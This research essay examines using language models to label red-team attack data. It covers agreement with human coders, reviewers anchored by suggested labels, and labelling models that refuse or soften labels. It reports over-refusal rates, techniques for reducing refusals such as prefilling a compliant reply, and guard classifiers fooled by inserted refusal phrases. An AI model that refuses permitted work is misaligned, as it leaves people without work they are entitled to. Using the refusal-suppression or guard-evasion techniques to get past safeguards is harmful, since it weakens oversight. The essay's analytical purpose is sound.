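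*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also compared large models with human raters. Seventeen pairs of graduate students gave 984 prompts from an Anthropic dataset to three small models. Each pair ranked the three replies to a prompt by harmfulness, giving harmless replies a 0. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then ranked the same replies by the same criteria. Similarity, measured by rank-biased overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 to 0.60 between the large models' rankings and the students', and 0.70 to 0.79 among the large models' own rankings.

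The students also found harm more often than the large models did. The gap was smallest for one small model's replies, of which the students judged 61% harmful and Claude judged 56% harmful. The three models came from different companies, but their judgments were more like each other's than like people's. A panel of several models may therefore remove less error than it seems to, because voting doesn't remove errors that all three share.

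Models don't always find less harm than people, though. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments without seeing any model's labels. Of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile, they marked only 61% as hostile too. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of all the comments about immigration as hostile and the crowd marked 21.7% of its test items, but these similar rates aren't evidence of agreement, because the researchers had deliberately weighted the crowd's sample towards comments that a model had labelled hostile.

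The wording of the question had a large effect on both people and models. In a pilot with a single question, the human coders reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then split the task into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. With the split questions, Krippendorff's alpha among the coders was 0.43 to 0.49. The change also removed most of GPT-5.2's excess hostile labels on some topics. On comments about welfare and economic competition, its share of hostile labels fell from 29 percentage points above the human share to less than one point above.

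It did not help with comments about border control, which every model variant marked as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 points. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that words about borders often occur with negative ones, whatever the writer's position. Agreement by topic ranged from 37% to 96%, so a red team that checked only overall agreement could miss a category in which most labels are wrong.

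In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models whether social media posts contained hate speech, without defining the term. Average kappa between human coders ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 across three datasets. The best model, Mistral Nemo, had a kappa of 0.30 to 0.34 with the human majority, and the other two were at or near chance. On one dataset of about 20,000 posts, Nemo missed only 620 hateful posts but flagged 7,175 harmless ones, while the other two each missed about 2,800 hateful posts. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

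Model labels that are unreliable for single texts can still be useful in bulk. Piot and colleagues simulated classifiers of different quality by flipping a share of the human labels at random, and then ranked the classifiers using language models' labels. The ranking based on Nemo's labels was almost the same as the one based on human labels. This was an easy test because the simulated errors were random, whereas real classifiers make systematic errors that a labelling model might share. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels mostly matched the human majority better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the labelling cost. Red teams benefit less from errors averaging out when they use the labels directly, for example to decide which attacks an expert should read.

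### Dialect, targets and the identity of the coder

Average agreement can also hide differences between groups of people. Researchers have separately examined differences by who wrote the text, whom it attacks and whose judgement the model matches.

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) used models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers put tweets in African-American English into categories such as hate or abuse more often than tweets in Standard American English, and wrongly flagged them more often. Mentioning the dialect in the labelling prompt increased the difference. Because the experiment tested the classifiers, training may have added to any bias in the labels. If the same bias affects attack data, a harmless request in African-American English could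 be counted as an attempt to elicit hate speech, making the hate speech cluster look larger than it is.

Piot and colleagues compared how much hate the majority vote of their three models missed for each target group. The rate of missed hate was 36% for posts about Jews and 30% for posts about Africans, but only about 9% for posts about refugees, men or white people. These percentages are probably shares of all posts about a group, not only the hateful ones, since the vote missed almost half of the hateful posts overall. The rates are unreliable for groups with very few posts. For example, the models missed all the hate against asexual people, but the dataset had only five posts about them.

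*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences in how often models agreed with coders from different demographic groups. It compared labels from three models, each given three prompts, with those of individual human coders on four tasks involving toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another, and the group they agreed with most changed from task to task. They agreed more often with white coders on offensiveness, for example, and less often on one of the toxicity tasks. The strongest predictor of agreement by far was how much the human coders disagreed about the text.

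Brown and colleagues conclude that models' under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern. Their evidence supports this only for groups of coders. They did not test whether models treat writers of different dialects alike, or whether models notice hate against some targets more readily than others. They also sorted coders into pairs of broad groups, such as white and non-white, which could hide differences within each group.

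### Judging a model against human disagreement

People usually defend labelling models by pointing out that human coders disagree too. A model can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Reviewers' agreement on whether the 2022 attacks succeeded was low, so a model that reached a kappa of 0.5 with them might look mediocre but would do about as well as another reviewer.

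Researchers should score human coders in the same way as the model, by comparing each with the majority vote of the others. A majority vote varies less than one person's labels, so a model's agreement with the majority will look too good next to the agreement between pairs of people. In the TikTok study, an expert labelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert's kappa was 0.73 against the crowd's majority vote but averaged 0.65 against individual crowdworkers, who averaged 0.47 with each other.

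*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. Researchers set one human coder aside and check, for each text, whether the coder or the model matches the remaining coders better. They repeat this for every coder. For each one, they compute

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the coder's average lead over the model, s is the standard deviation of the lead from text to text, n is the number of texts, and ε is the lead they will tolerate because a model is cheaper. The model wins against a coder if the lead is significantly smaller than ε, and it may replace the people if it wins against at least half of them.

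Suppose that, of 100 attacks, the coder does better on 11, the model on 9, and they tie on the rest. The coder's average lead is 0.02, and s is about 0.45. With ε = 0.1, t is about −1.8, significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The model wins even though it did slightly worse, so the choice of ε partly decides the outcome and should be reported.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) instead tests whether agreement stays statistically no worse when the model's labels replace a person's. It is meant for data in which the same people did not label every text, so it would suit the 2022 tags if the three reviewers varied between transcripts.

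Another argument for using models depends on what the labels are meant to estimate. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had models predict what share of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of the group had already rated each comment. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own ratings.

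Even a biased model can estimate a group's opinion more accurately than a single person's answer does, because individual answers vary so much. If 30% of a group find a comment toxic, one person's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 as an estimate of that share, and the average of k people's answers has an expected squared error of 0.21/k. A model that always answers 50% is off by 20 percentage points, so its squared error is 0.04, about the same as the average of five people's answers.

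The advantage disappears as the number of people grows, because adding people reduces random variation but not the model's bias. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse for small or very specific groups, because the training data contain less about them. And a red team often doesn't want a group's average opinion. Whether the letter to the aunt counts as fraud depends on the codebook, not on how many people would call it that. The models became less accurate when they reasoned at length, which Amin and colleagues attribute to a shift from estimating people's opinions to applying a rule. For a red team with a written codebook, applying a rule may be the right behaviour.

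Low agreement between human coders is also a reason to suspect the codebook. If three people can't agree whether attacks belong under fraud or manipulation, a model can do no worse than they do and still produce unreliable labels. The TikTok coders agreed far more once the question was split in two, and a rule for overlapping categories might also improve agreement on attacks.

It also helps to score the model separately on the attacks that all the coders gave the same label. When the crowd was unanimous, the TikTok expert agreed with it on 96% of comments, compared with 88% overall. A model that departs from a unanimous label has probably made a mistake, but when the coders were split, its choice may be as good as theirs.

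A model that matches the human ceiling can still distort the results more than a human coder with the same score. When three people label the same attacks, a majority vote will often correct their occasional errors, but a single model that labels every case of elder abuse as fraud will repeat that error throughout a set of 38,961 attacks. The overall kappa would barely change, because such cases are rare. If one attack in 500 involves an old person, a random sample of 1,000 contains about two, too few to measure agreement on that category.

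A team that cares about a rare harm therefore needs extra cases for its coders. If those cases come only from attacks the model gave that label, the coders can find its false alarms but none of its misses. The sample should also include attacks from the categories where the missed cases are likely to be, such as fraud, harassment and medical advice, and the coders should label the attacks without seeing the model's labels.

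## How suggested labels change what human reviewers choose

A common way to combine model speed with human judgement is to have the model label every attack and people check the labels. This works only if reviewers reject labels they would not have chosen themselves, and experiments on related tasks suggest that they often accept such labels.

### Why a reviewer accepts a label

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards a suggested answer. A reviewer who would have chosen "manipulation" for the letter to the aunt may accept "fraud" when it is suggested, even after reading the letter with care, because the suggestion ends their search for a label early.

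Inattention leaves the same record. A reviewer who clicks "accept" without reading would also have accepted "piracy" for the letter.

A reviewer can also accept a suggested label for a good reason. They might read attack 10, the chemist in a novel, as harmless creative writing until the suggestion "drug manufacturing" makes them notice that the chemist's speech is a recipe. This justified correction improves the final label.

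A reviewer may accept a suggested label because it anchored their judgment, because they weren't paying attention, or because it helped them correct a mistake. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a log of accepted labels. They need a comparison group that labels the same attacks without suggestions, and some suggestions they know are wrong. Anchored reviewers will choose plausible wrong labels more often than the comparison group does, and inattentive reviewers will accept absurd ones too. If suggestions only prompt justified corrections, reviewers will adopt the right ones and reject the rest.

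### An experiment with 410 reviewers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared assisted and unassisted labelling in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The texts were excerpts from recorded community discussions, 200 from New York about Covid and vaccination and 200 from Boston about the concerns of marginalized communities. The New York codebook had 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and the Boston one had 41. Each crowdworker took part in only one condition. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

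The control group saw no suggestions. Other New York groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlighted options in the answer form. The researchers also tested the "Suggested tags" list with Llama 3.1 70B's labels on the New York excerpts and with GPT-4's labels on the Boston excerpts.

They measured how many of the model's suggestions the reviewers also chose:

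R = |A ∩ H| / |A|

Here A is the set of labels the model suggested for an excerpt and H is the set that enough reviewers chose. If the model suggests fraud and manipulation for the letter to the aunt, and the majority chooses manipulation and elder abuse, R is 1/2. R doesn't count elder abuse, so it can't show whether suggestions stop people from adding labels of their own.

The table gives the average R for the New York excerpts. The unassisted column uses GPT-4's labels, so it is not a baseline for Llama.

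| Reviewers who must choose a label | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown | Llama's labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The 38% came from the group with highlighted answers, so the design of the form affects how much a suggestion influences people's choices. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

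Inattention probably doesn't explain much of this. Each reviewer's set included two check questions on which nearly everyone had agreed in a pilot. Reviewers got about 12% of these wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. Those with GPT-4's suggestions also spent longer on each New York excerpt, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 in the control group. They had an extra question to answer about the quality of the suggestions, which may account for some of the difference, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time. People who saw suggestions were also more confident in their answers. The check questions were easy, however, so they could detect reviewers who weren't reading but not those who read the text and then deferred to the suggestions.

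It is harder to rule out that the suggestions corrected real mistakes, because the experiment had no expert answer key. Crowdworkers choosing among 20 labels will overlook some that apply, and a list can remind them. For example, unassisted majorities applied "Basing decisions on data" to four New York excerpts, while majorities who saw GPT-4's plain list applied it to 19. The label went from the rarest of the personal motives for health decisions to a tie for second place. Either the unassisted reviewers missed most of the cases or the model's broader reading of the label replaced theirs. An appendix lists only 12 uses of the label by GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with 19 unless reviewers also added it unprompted. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

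A red team could see the same effect in its statistics. If the labelling model applies the label "manipulation" broadly and reviewers follow its suggestions, manipulation could appear several times more common than in last year's hand-labelled set, even though the attacks were the same.

### How reviewed labels inflate the model's score

Reviewed labels are tempting as an answer key, because people have checked each one. But using them to score the model that suggested them is circular:

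1. The model suggests a label for each attack.
2. Reviewers adopt some suggestions that they would not have chosen on their own.
3. The team stores the reviewed labels as its reference labels.
4. The team scores the model against the reference labels, and every adopted suggestion counts as a correct answer.

Suppose that unassisted reviewers would choose the model's label for a share a of the attacks, and that on the remaining attacks they adopt its label with probability p. If nobody moves away from a suggestion, the measured agreement is

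m = a + (1 − a)p

If reviewers would have chosen the model's label 60% of the time anyway (p = 0.6) and adopt half of its other suggestions (a = 0.5), the model scores 0.8. It would also score 0.8 if reviewers agreed with it 80% of the time on their own and adopted none of its other suggestions, so the score alone isn't enough to tell how good the model is. By the same rough calculation, the rise from 40% to between 81% and 87% in the New York figures means that majorities adopted 68% to 78% of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out.

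Schroeder and colleagues also calculated how the suggestions affected the models' F1 scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the majority labels of unassisted reviewers. Both averaged 0.79 when the same model labels were compared with those of reviewers who had seen that model's suggestions.

The formula also implies that a model's score can rise most on the labels where it started lowest, since (1 − a) is largest there. The biggest rise was on "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's F1 went from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score did not change on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it already had 0.81. A very low starting score may mean that the model understands a label differently from people, and in that case reviewers who accept its suggestions hide the difference.

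*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) sorts 2,123 conversations between users and the companion chatbot Replika into eight kinds of harm, including manipulation and self-harm, plus "no harm". A trained annotator labelled the conversations independently. Twenty models also labelled them, and the models' most common answer agreed with the annotator's at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels "using the model predictions as a reference" and decided the final version. Scored against these final labels, the same 20 models had accuracies from 26% to about 86%.

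Some of those revisions were probably justified, because one person labelling two thousand conversations makes mistakes. But the paper doesn't report how many labels changed or how the models scored against the first version, so readers can't tell how much of the 86% comes from the revision. The procedure also favours models that resemble the majority. A model that alone agreed with the annotator's first label would lose a point if the annotator then changed it. Publishing both versions of the labels would take almost no effort and would let readers measure the effect of the revision.

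### Higher agreement on a wrong label

Suggested labels raise agreement between reviewers whether or not the suggestions are correct, because they push everyone toward the same choice. Teams often treat agreement as evidence that labels are reliable, but it is weaker evidence when reviewers have seen the same suggestions.

Suppose the letter to the aunt contains no lie, so the codebook rules out fraud and the correct label is manipulation. Without a suggestion, 40% of reviewers choose manipulation, 30% fraud and 30% elder abuse. The model then suggests fraud, and each reviewer adopts the suggestion with probability 0.7 and otherwise chooses as before.

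| | No suggestion | "Fraud" suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who choose manipulation | 40% | 12% |
| Reviewers who choose fraud | 30% | 79% |
| Chance that two reviewers agree | 34% | 65% |
| Chance that at least three of five choose fraud | 16% | 93% |

Agreement nearly doubles while the share of correct answers falls by more than two-thirds. The last row shows why majority voting doesn't help. A vote corrects errors that reviewers make independently, but here reviewers tend to make the same error, so voting makes a wrong result nearly certain, and adding reviewers would make it even more likely.

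Higher agreement is therefore an improvement only if the team has other evidence that the model applies the label better than the reviewers do. When reviewers have seen suggestions, a report should also give the agreement among reviewers who saw none.

### Experts who drew up lists of topics

The New York and Boston reviewers were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, worked with four policy experts on transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Their study is small, but it covers both proposing categories and applying them.

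Two experts received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had labelled, while two others worked without help. The assisted pair ended up with 12 topics and the unassisted pair with 27. The assisted experts mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and seldom added their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely: policing and surveillance, civil society advocacy, policy institutions, transportation and academia. These five were fairly rare, each covering about 5% of the text on average in the later unassisted labelling, but the experts argued hard to keep policing and surveillance.

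Elder abuse could disappear from a red team's list in the same way. A reviewer who starts from a tidy list will probably improve its entries, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing one. But each group had two people, so some of the difference between 12 topics and 27 may come from personal habit.

The experts next applied the final list to new transcripts, each labelling one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4 had a precision of 44% and a recall of 58% against the unassisted labels, and 71% and 80% against the assisted ones, so the circular effect appeared with experts too.

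Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts were much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. These averages cover only three people, because Choi and colleagues excluded a fourth who had been interrupted. One of the three went from 87 words a minute to 330, and another only from 110 to 130. The fastest expert's agreement with GPT-4 barely rose, from 0.60 to 0.62, while the interrupted expert's rose from 0.29 to 0.84. These comparisons also involve different transcripts, so they mainly show how much people vary. Suggestions may save more time on hour-long interviews than on short excerpts, which would matter for a red team reviewing long agent records.

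### Which errors reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and deliberately made some of them wrong. They distinguished accepting a wrong suggestion (undercorrection) from rejecting a right one (overcorrection).

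Reviewers caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors where they had to apply the written definitions. Harm labelling consists largely of applying written definitions. A reviewer will easily reject "piracy" for the letter to the aunt, but to reject "fraud" they must remember that the codebook requires a false statement and check the letter for one.

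A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect. Reviewers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors. People with a low opinion of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, which suggests that a team should not staff its reviews only with people who like the tool. When reviewers had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

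Every reviewer in this study saw suggested labels, so the study can't show how many of the errors they missed in the suggestions they would also have made on their own. Some reviewers may have misunderstood the definitions.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) used the material closest to red-team data, a dataset of conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a chatbot. In the study, 232 people judged whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic, and the correct answer was the majority vote of the dataset's original annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time without AI help, 48.2% when they saw only a model's label of "toxic" or "not toxic", and 60.9% when a different model identified a relevant feature, such as "promotes violence", with an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

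Specific evidence improved people's judgement, but the bare label did not. This isn't a clean test of anchoring, because everyone also saw an earlier label from one group of human annotators. That label matched the majority about 85% of the time across the whole dataset, so participants who scored about 50% evidently weren't copying it, unless the conversations they saw were unusually hard. People do not always follow a label they are shown, and how strongly it influences them probably depends on the task and on how much they trust the source.

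### The missing test on attack labels

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers of red-team attacks to see or not see harm labels suggested by a model. Applying the New York result to these reviewers would mean extrapolating from themes in community conversations to categories of harm, and from crowdworkers to reviewers who may have had training.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that people's harm ratings differed by as much as 100 points between equivalent prompts worded differently, so a suggested label could easily change such judgements. Suggestions may matter less for the many attacks that are blatant, such as requests for a nerve agent, which hardly anyone would need help to label.

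An experiment could use 300 attacks from the 2022 set, with five reviewers for each attack in each of five conditions. That makes 7,500 judgements, about as many as Schroeder and colleagues collected.

| What the reviewer sees | What the condition helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The attack alone | Unassisted labelling |
| The model's actual label | The effect of ordinary review |
| A plausible wrong label, such as "fraud" for the letter | Anchoring |
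| An absurd label, such as "piracy" | Inattention |
| The model's actual label, after the reviewer has recorded their own | The effect of labelling blind first |

Experts would decide the correct labels beforehand, using a codebook with a rule for overlapping categories, and the researchers would separately analyse any attack the experts couldn't agree on. Each reviewer would see an attack only once. To measure anchoring, the researchers would calculate how much more often reviewers choose "fraud" than in the unassisted condition, then subtract the part that the absurd labels show to be inattention. Reviewers should also be able to answer that no category fits, so that the researchers can see whether suggestions make people less likely to propose new categories.

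The sample should favour hard cases. In a comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight automatic evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of 1,040 replies. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successful attacks, so the cases on which judges disagree may be those a red team most needs to get right. Suggested labels also have the most room to change reviewers' decisions on these cases.

### Remedies

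In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo judged from short texts whether a speaker was, for example, an adult or a vegetarian. They recorded their own answer before they saw the model's. A senior expert reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

The model was still useful as a second reader. In a sample weighted towards disagreements, the original human labels were nearly always right when they assigned an attribute, but they often missed about half of the cases where it applied. For example, the model caught the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the human labels had missed. Blind-first labelling should preserve this kind of help.

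Gao and colleagues chose this order as a precaution and did not compare it with showing suggestions first, so its benefit is unmeasured. GPT-4o could still influence the labels, because it had helped the experts expand the guidelines that the annotators followed, and the senior expert could see its answers. A red team that copies the method should store the reviewer's first label, the final label and the reason for any change. The team would lose any time that suggestions might save, but the New York and Boston results suggest that this saving may be small on short texts.

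Schroeder and colleagues propose showing reviewers several alternative labels and the model's confidence, but did not test either. A reviewer who sees both "fraud" and "manipulation" has to compare their definitions, which should weaken the influence of any single label. Alternatives won't help with a category the model doesn't suggest, such as elder abuse. The form could include a "none of these" option that takes no more effort to choose than the others, since the emissions study suggests that people reject fewer suggestions when rejection means extra work. It could also show the relevant passage from the attack instead of a label, which has some support from the toxicity experiment. But an explanation can make a wrong label more convincing, and that experiment did not test misleading explanations.

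For a control sample, people label a random set of attacks without ever seeing the model's labels, and nobody later revises their labels in response to the model's. With 400 attacks, about 1% of the 2022 set, the team can estimate agreement to within about five percentage points. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) follows a similar principle by testing its checking program on comments that people had already labelled for earlier studies. That program flags doubtful model labels, and people review only those, so they don't see the wrong labels it misses.

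The control sample is the most valuable of these remedies because it also lets the team measure the problem. Suppose the model agrees with unassisted labels on a share a of the attacks and with reviewed labels on a share m. When reviewers would have chosen a different label from the model's, the team can estimate how often they accept the model's label anyway as p = (m − a)/(1 − a). Agreement of 50% on the control sample and 80% after review gives p = 0.6. The reviewed labels then mostly repeat the model's, so the team should report the 50% as the model's agreement with human reviewers.

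## Refusals and softened wording in labels for harmful material

Red-team data consist largely of material that developers train their models to avoid, so a labelling model may refuse to label a cluster or may write a label that doesn't hint at what the attacker wanted. Reviewers would then have no label to correct, or would probably not question a wrong one.

### Four failures

The table shows four ways in which a labelling model can fail on harmful material, with invented outputs for four of the twelve attacks.

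| Failure | Attack | Output | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 9 Nerve agent | "I can't help with this request." | No label |
| Softened label | 5 Spouse's messages | "Relationship advice" | Vaguer and milder than the attack |
| Silent omission | 10 Chemist in novel | "Write a scene for a novel about a chemist" | Accurate, but leaves out the methamphetamine |
| Answering the request | 12 Hates its makers | "I don't hate the people who made me." | Replies to the attacker and doesn't describe the attack |

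A model that treats an attack quoted in its prompt as a message to itself answers the attack instead of labeling it. For attack 11, it might write kind advice about eating disorders. For attack 2, it might write the phone script, which would add new harmful text to the record.

In a pipeline like Clio, these failures also change the clusters, because the clustering uses only the model's answers. Refusals resemble each other, so k-means would probably group them together, mixing nerve agents with ethnic insults. An attack about spying that the model described as "relationship advice" would end up hidden among harmless questions about marriage.

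Open refusals are the easiest failure to detect because they use stock phrases and match nothing on the list of labels. When the model answers the request in an attack instead of describing it, the output usually breaks the expected format too. A softened label or an incomplete summary looks like a good one, and only someone who reads the attack can tell the difference.

An automated pipeline can miss even explicit refusals. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by a separate classifier that screens Claude's output carries a marker, but a refusal written by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. When a team submits requests in bulk, a request blocked by a classifier comes back as "succeeded", so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. A classifier can also stop the model partway through its answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers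 to discard this partial output, since an incomplete summary could otherwise be mistaken for a complete one.

### Why safety training can cause them

Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some that only look harmful. In one experiment in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models withstood more than 90% of harmful prompts after safety training, but also rejected over 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. Each training example also changes a model's behaviour on similar prompts, and harmful and harmful-looking prompts are similar by the paper's measure.

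*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a related explanation. The harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse that wording too. For example, if the data included many requests for fraudulent phone scripts, "phone script" might become a trigger for refusal.

A labelling prompt is difficult for such a model because it contains the entire attack, including its triggers, and only the surrounding instruction shows that the task is legitimate. Softened labels and omissions are plausibly a weaker form of the same habit, in which the model does the task but avoids explicit words, though neither paper tests this. Chat models probably also answer the attack's request because developers train them to respond to whatever request they receive.

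The transcript itself can also lead to a label that is too mild, because the target model sometimes apologizes, says it can't help, and then helps. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine versions of safety guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless, and found that inserting a refusal phrase could change the verdict from harmful to harmless while the harmful content stayed the same. In two of the datasets used to train such guards, replies to harmful prompts were almost always labelled "unharmful" if they contained a refusal. A general-purpose labelling model has different training and may not make the same mistake, but a red team should check transcripts in which the target refuses and then complies, because these successful attacks can look like failures.

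### How often models refuse

The most detailed figures come from a related task, rewriting hateful and offensive posts in neutral language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models from five developers on posts from three English datasets with about 47,000 items in all. Every model received the same one-sentence instruction, and Microsoft's Phi-4 judged the outputs. A response counted as a refusal if the model declined, or if it rewrote the post but added moral advice.

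Across nine models and several datasets, refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%. Mixtral had the lowest rate on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%), so a team can't assume that a model's refusal rate on one set of attacks will hold for another. The dataset with the most refusals also mentions the most social groups, which Im and colleagues suggest made the models overestimate the harm.

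They then compared the groups that the posts attacked, using the ratio

R = (group's share of the refused posts) / (group's share of all posts)

The ratio is the group's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. A ratio of 1 means that the models refused posts about the group as often as posts in general.

| Target of the post | Average R |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
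| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The models refused posts about nationality roughly twice as often as posts about gender and sex. They also tended to refuse the more toxic posts, but swear words had less effect on refusals. In the dataset with the most refusals, only about 20% of the refused posts contained any.

Models may refuse to label posts less often than they refuse to rewrite them, because a rewritten post must keep the meaning of the original, while a label can be a single word. The study also used one fixed prompt and mostly small models, and it relied on Phi-4 both to assign the target groups and to detect refusals. Its ratios are better evidence that refusal rates differ between target groups than of which groups' posts a current model would most often refuse to label.

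Models can also refuse labelling tasks at high rates. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked the model to decide whether memes were hateful. It refused 144 of the 487 it processed, or 30%. When they sent the images from the refused memes without their captions, the model refused half of them again, including a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. They attributed the original refusals of the other half to the captions, although the combination of caption and image could also have been the cause.

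Their paper shows how the treatment of refusals affects what the results appear to show. The headline scores cover only the 343 memes that the model labelled, but an appendix counts every refusal as a verdict of "hateful". The table of errors is described as excluding refusals, yet it adds up to 487 memes, 144 more than the model labelled. If the table follows the appendix, 144 of its 217 "hateful" verdicts are refusals, and a reader would think that the model found hate in memes it had declined to judge.

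Other evidence suggests that many models readily process harmful text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine harmless tasks, including translation and summarization. For translation, about half of the texts led to harmful output on average. For the average text, Alibaba's Qwen3 produced harmful output on 3.9 of the nine tasks, and Meta's Llama 3 on only 0.18. A model can score low by refusing or by writing a bland summary, so Llama 3 may have refused the tasks or softened the material.

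Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it encounters harmful material in an innocent task, as a professional code of ethics requires of translators. Labelling attacks is an innocent task that involves harmful material, so developers who followed this advice without an exception for analysis would make their models worse at labelling.

### What refusals do to the totals

Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks are attempts to get instructions for weapons, and the labelling model refuses to label 30% of these but only 5% of the rest.

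| | Attacks | Refused | Labelled | Share of labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 200 | 60 | 140 | 15.6% |
| All others | 800 | 40 | 760 | 84.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 100% |

Weapons make up 20% of the attacks but 15.6% of the labelled set. In general, if a type's true share is s, and the model refuses a fraction r₁ of that type and r₂ of everything else, its share of the labelled set is

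s′ = s(1 − r₁) / [s(1 − r₁) + (1 − s)(1 − r₂)]

The share is distorted only when the two refusal rates differ. If they are equal, s′ = s, however many attacks the model refuses.

The example uses a larger ratio R than the rewriting study would suggest. The model refuses 30% of weapons attacks and 10% of all attacks, so R is 3. With the study's ratio of 1.63 for nationality and the same overall refusal rate, the share of weapons attacks would fall only from 20% to 18.6%.

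Even a moderate distortion matters when a team compares two periods. If the team switches between them to a labelling model that never refuses, the weapons share in the example rises from 15.6% to 20%, an apparent increase of more than a quarter, even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. Refusals can also make a category look milder than it is if models are most likely to refuse its most extreme attacks.

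Softened labels distort the count more than refusals do. If the model had labelled the same 60 weapons attacks "chemistry question", the weapons share would be 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. Because all 1,000 attacks would have a label, no gap in the data would prompt anyone to look for the 60 mislabelled ones.

### Clio's countermeasures

Tamkin and colleagues expected evasive output and wrote several measures against it into Clio's prompts.

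One way to reduce refusals and softened wording is to state the purpose of the work in the prompt. The prompt for conversation summaries includes the claim that "specificity around potentially harmful conversations is necessary for effective monitoring" and an instruction to assume neither good nor bad faith. Later prompts also include a statement that the work serves safety and moderation. This gives the model a reason to treat the attack as material for analysis.

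A second way to reduce refusals and softened wording is to give blunt examples. One example summary describes a user who asked how to make anthrax. The naming prompt recommends a name that specifies fantasy sexual role-play, down to the creatures involved, over "Write erotic content". Such examples show how much detail the researchers want, which an instruction to "be specific" leaves open.

The third is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. Clio's request ends with a partial answer beginning "Sure, the privacy-preserving answer to the question about the preceding conversation is", and a refusal would be an odd way to continue that sentence. Clio also inserts a short acknowledgement, written as if by the model, between the conversation and the question about it. This may help the model tell the quoted attack from its own instructions.

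The fourth concerns only the test data. The "helpful-only" Claude that wrote narrower topics for the synthetic conversations had been trained without refusals. Developers outside Anthropic would need a substitute, and removing refusals evidently does not guarantee realistic test material. Chu and colleagues used a small open model tuned to comply with every request, but OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged only 1,357 of the model's 2,500 answers to harmful questions as harmful.

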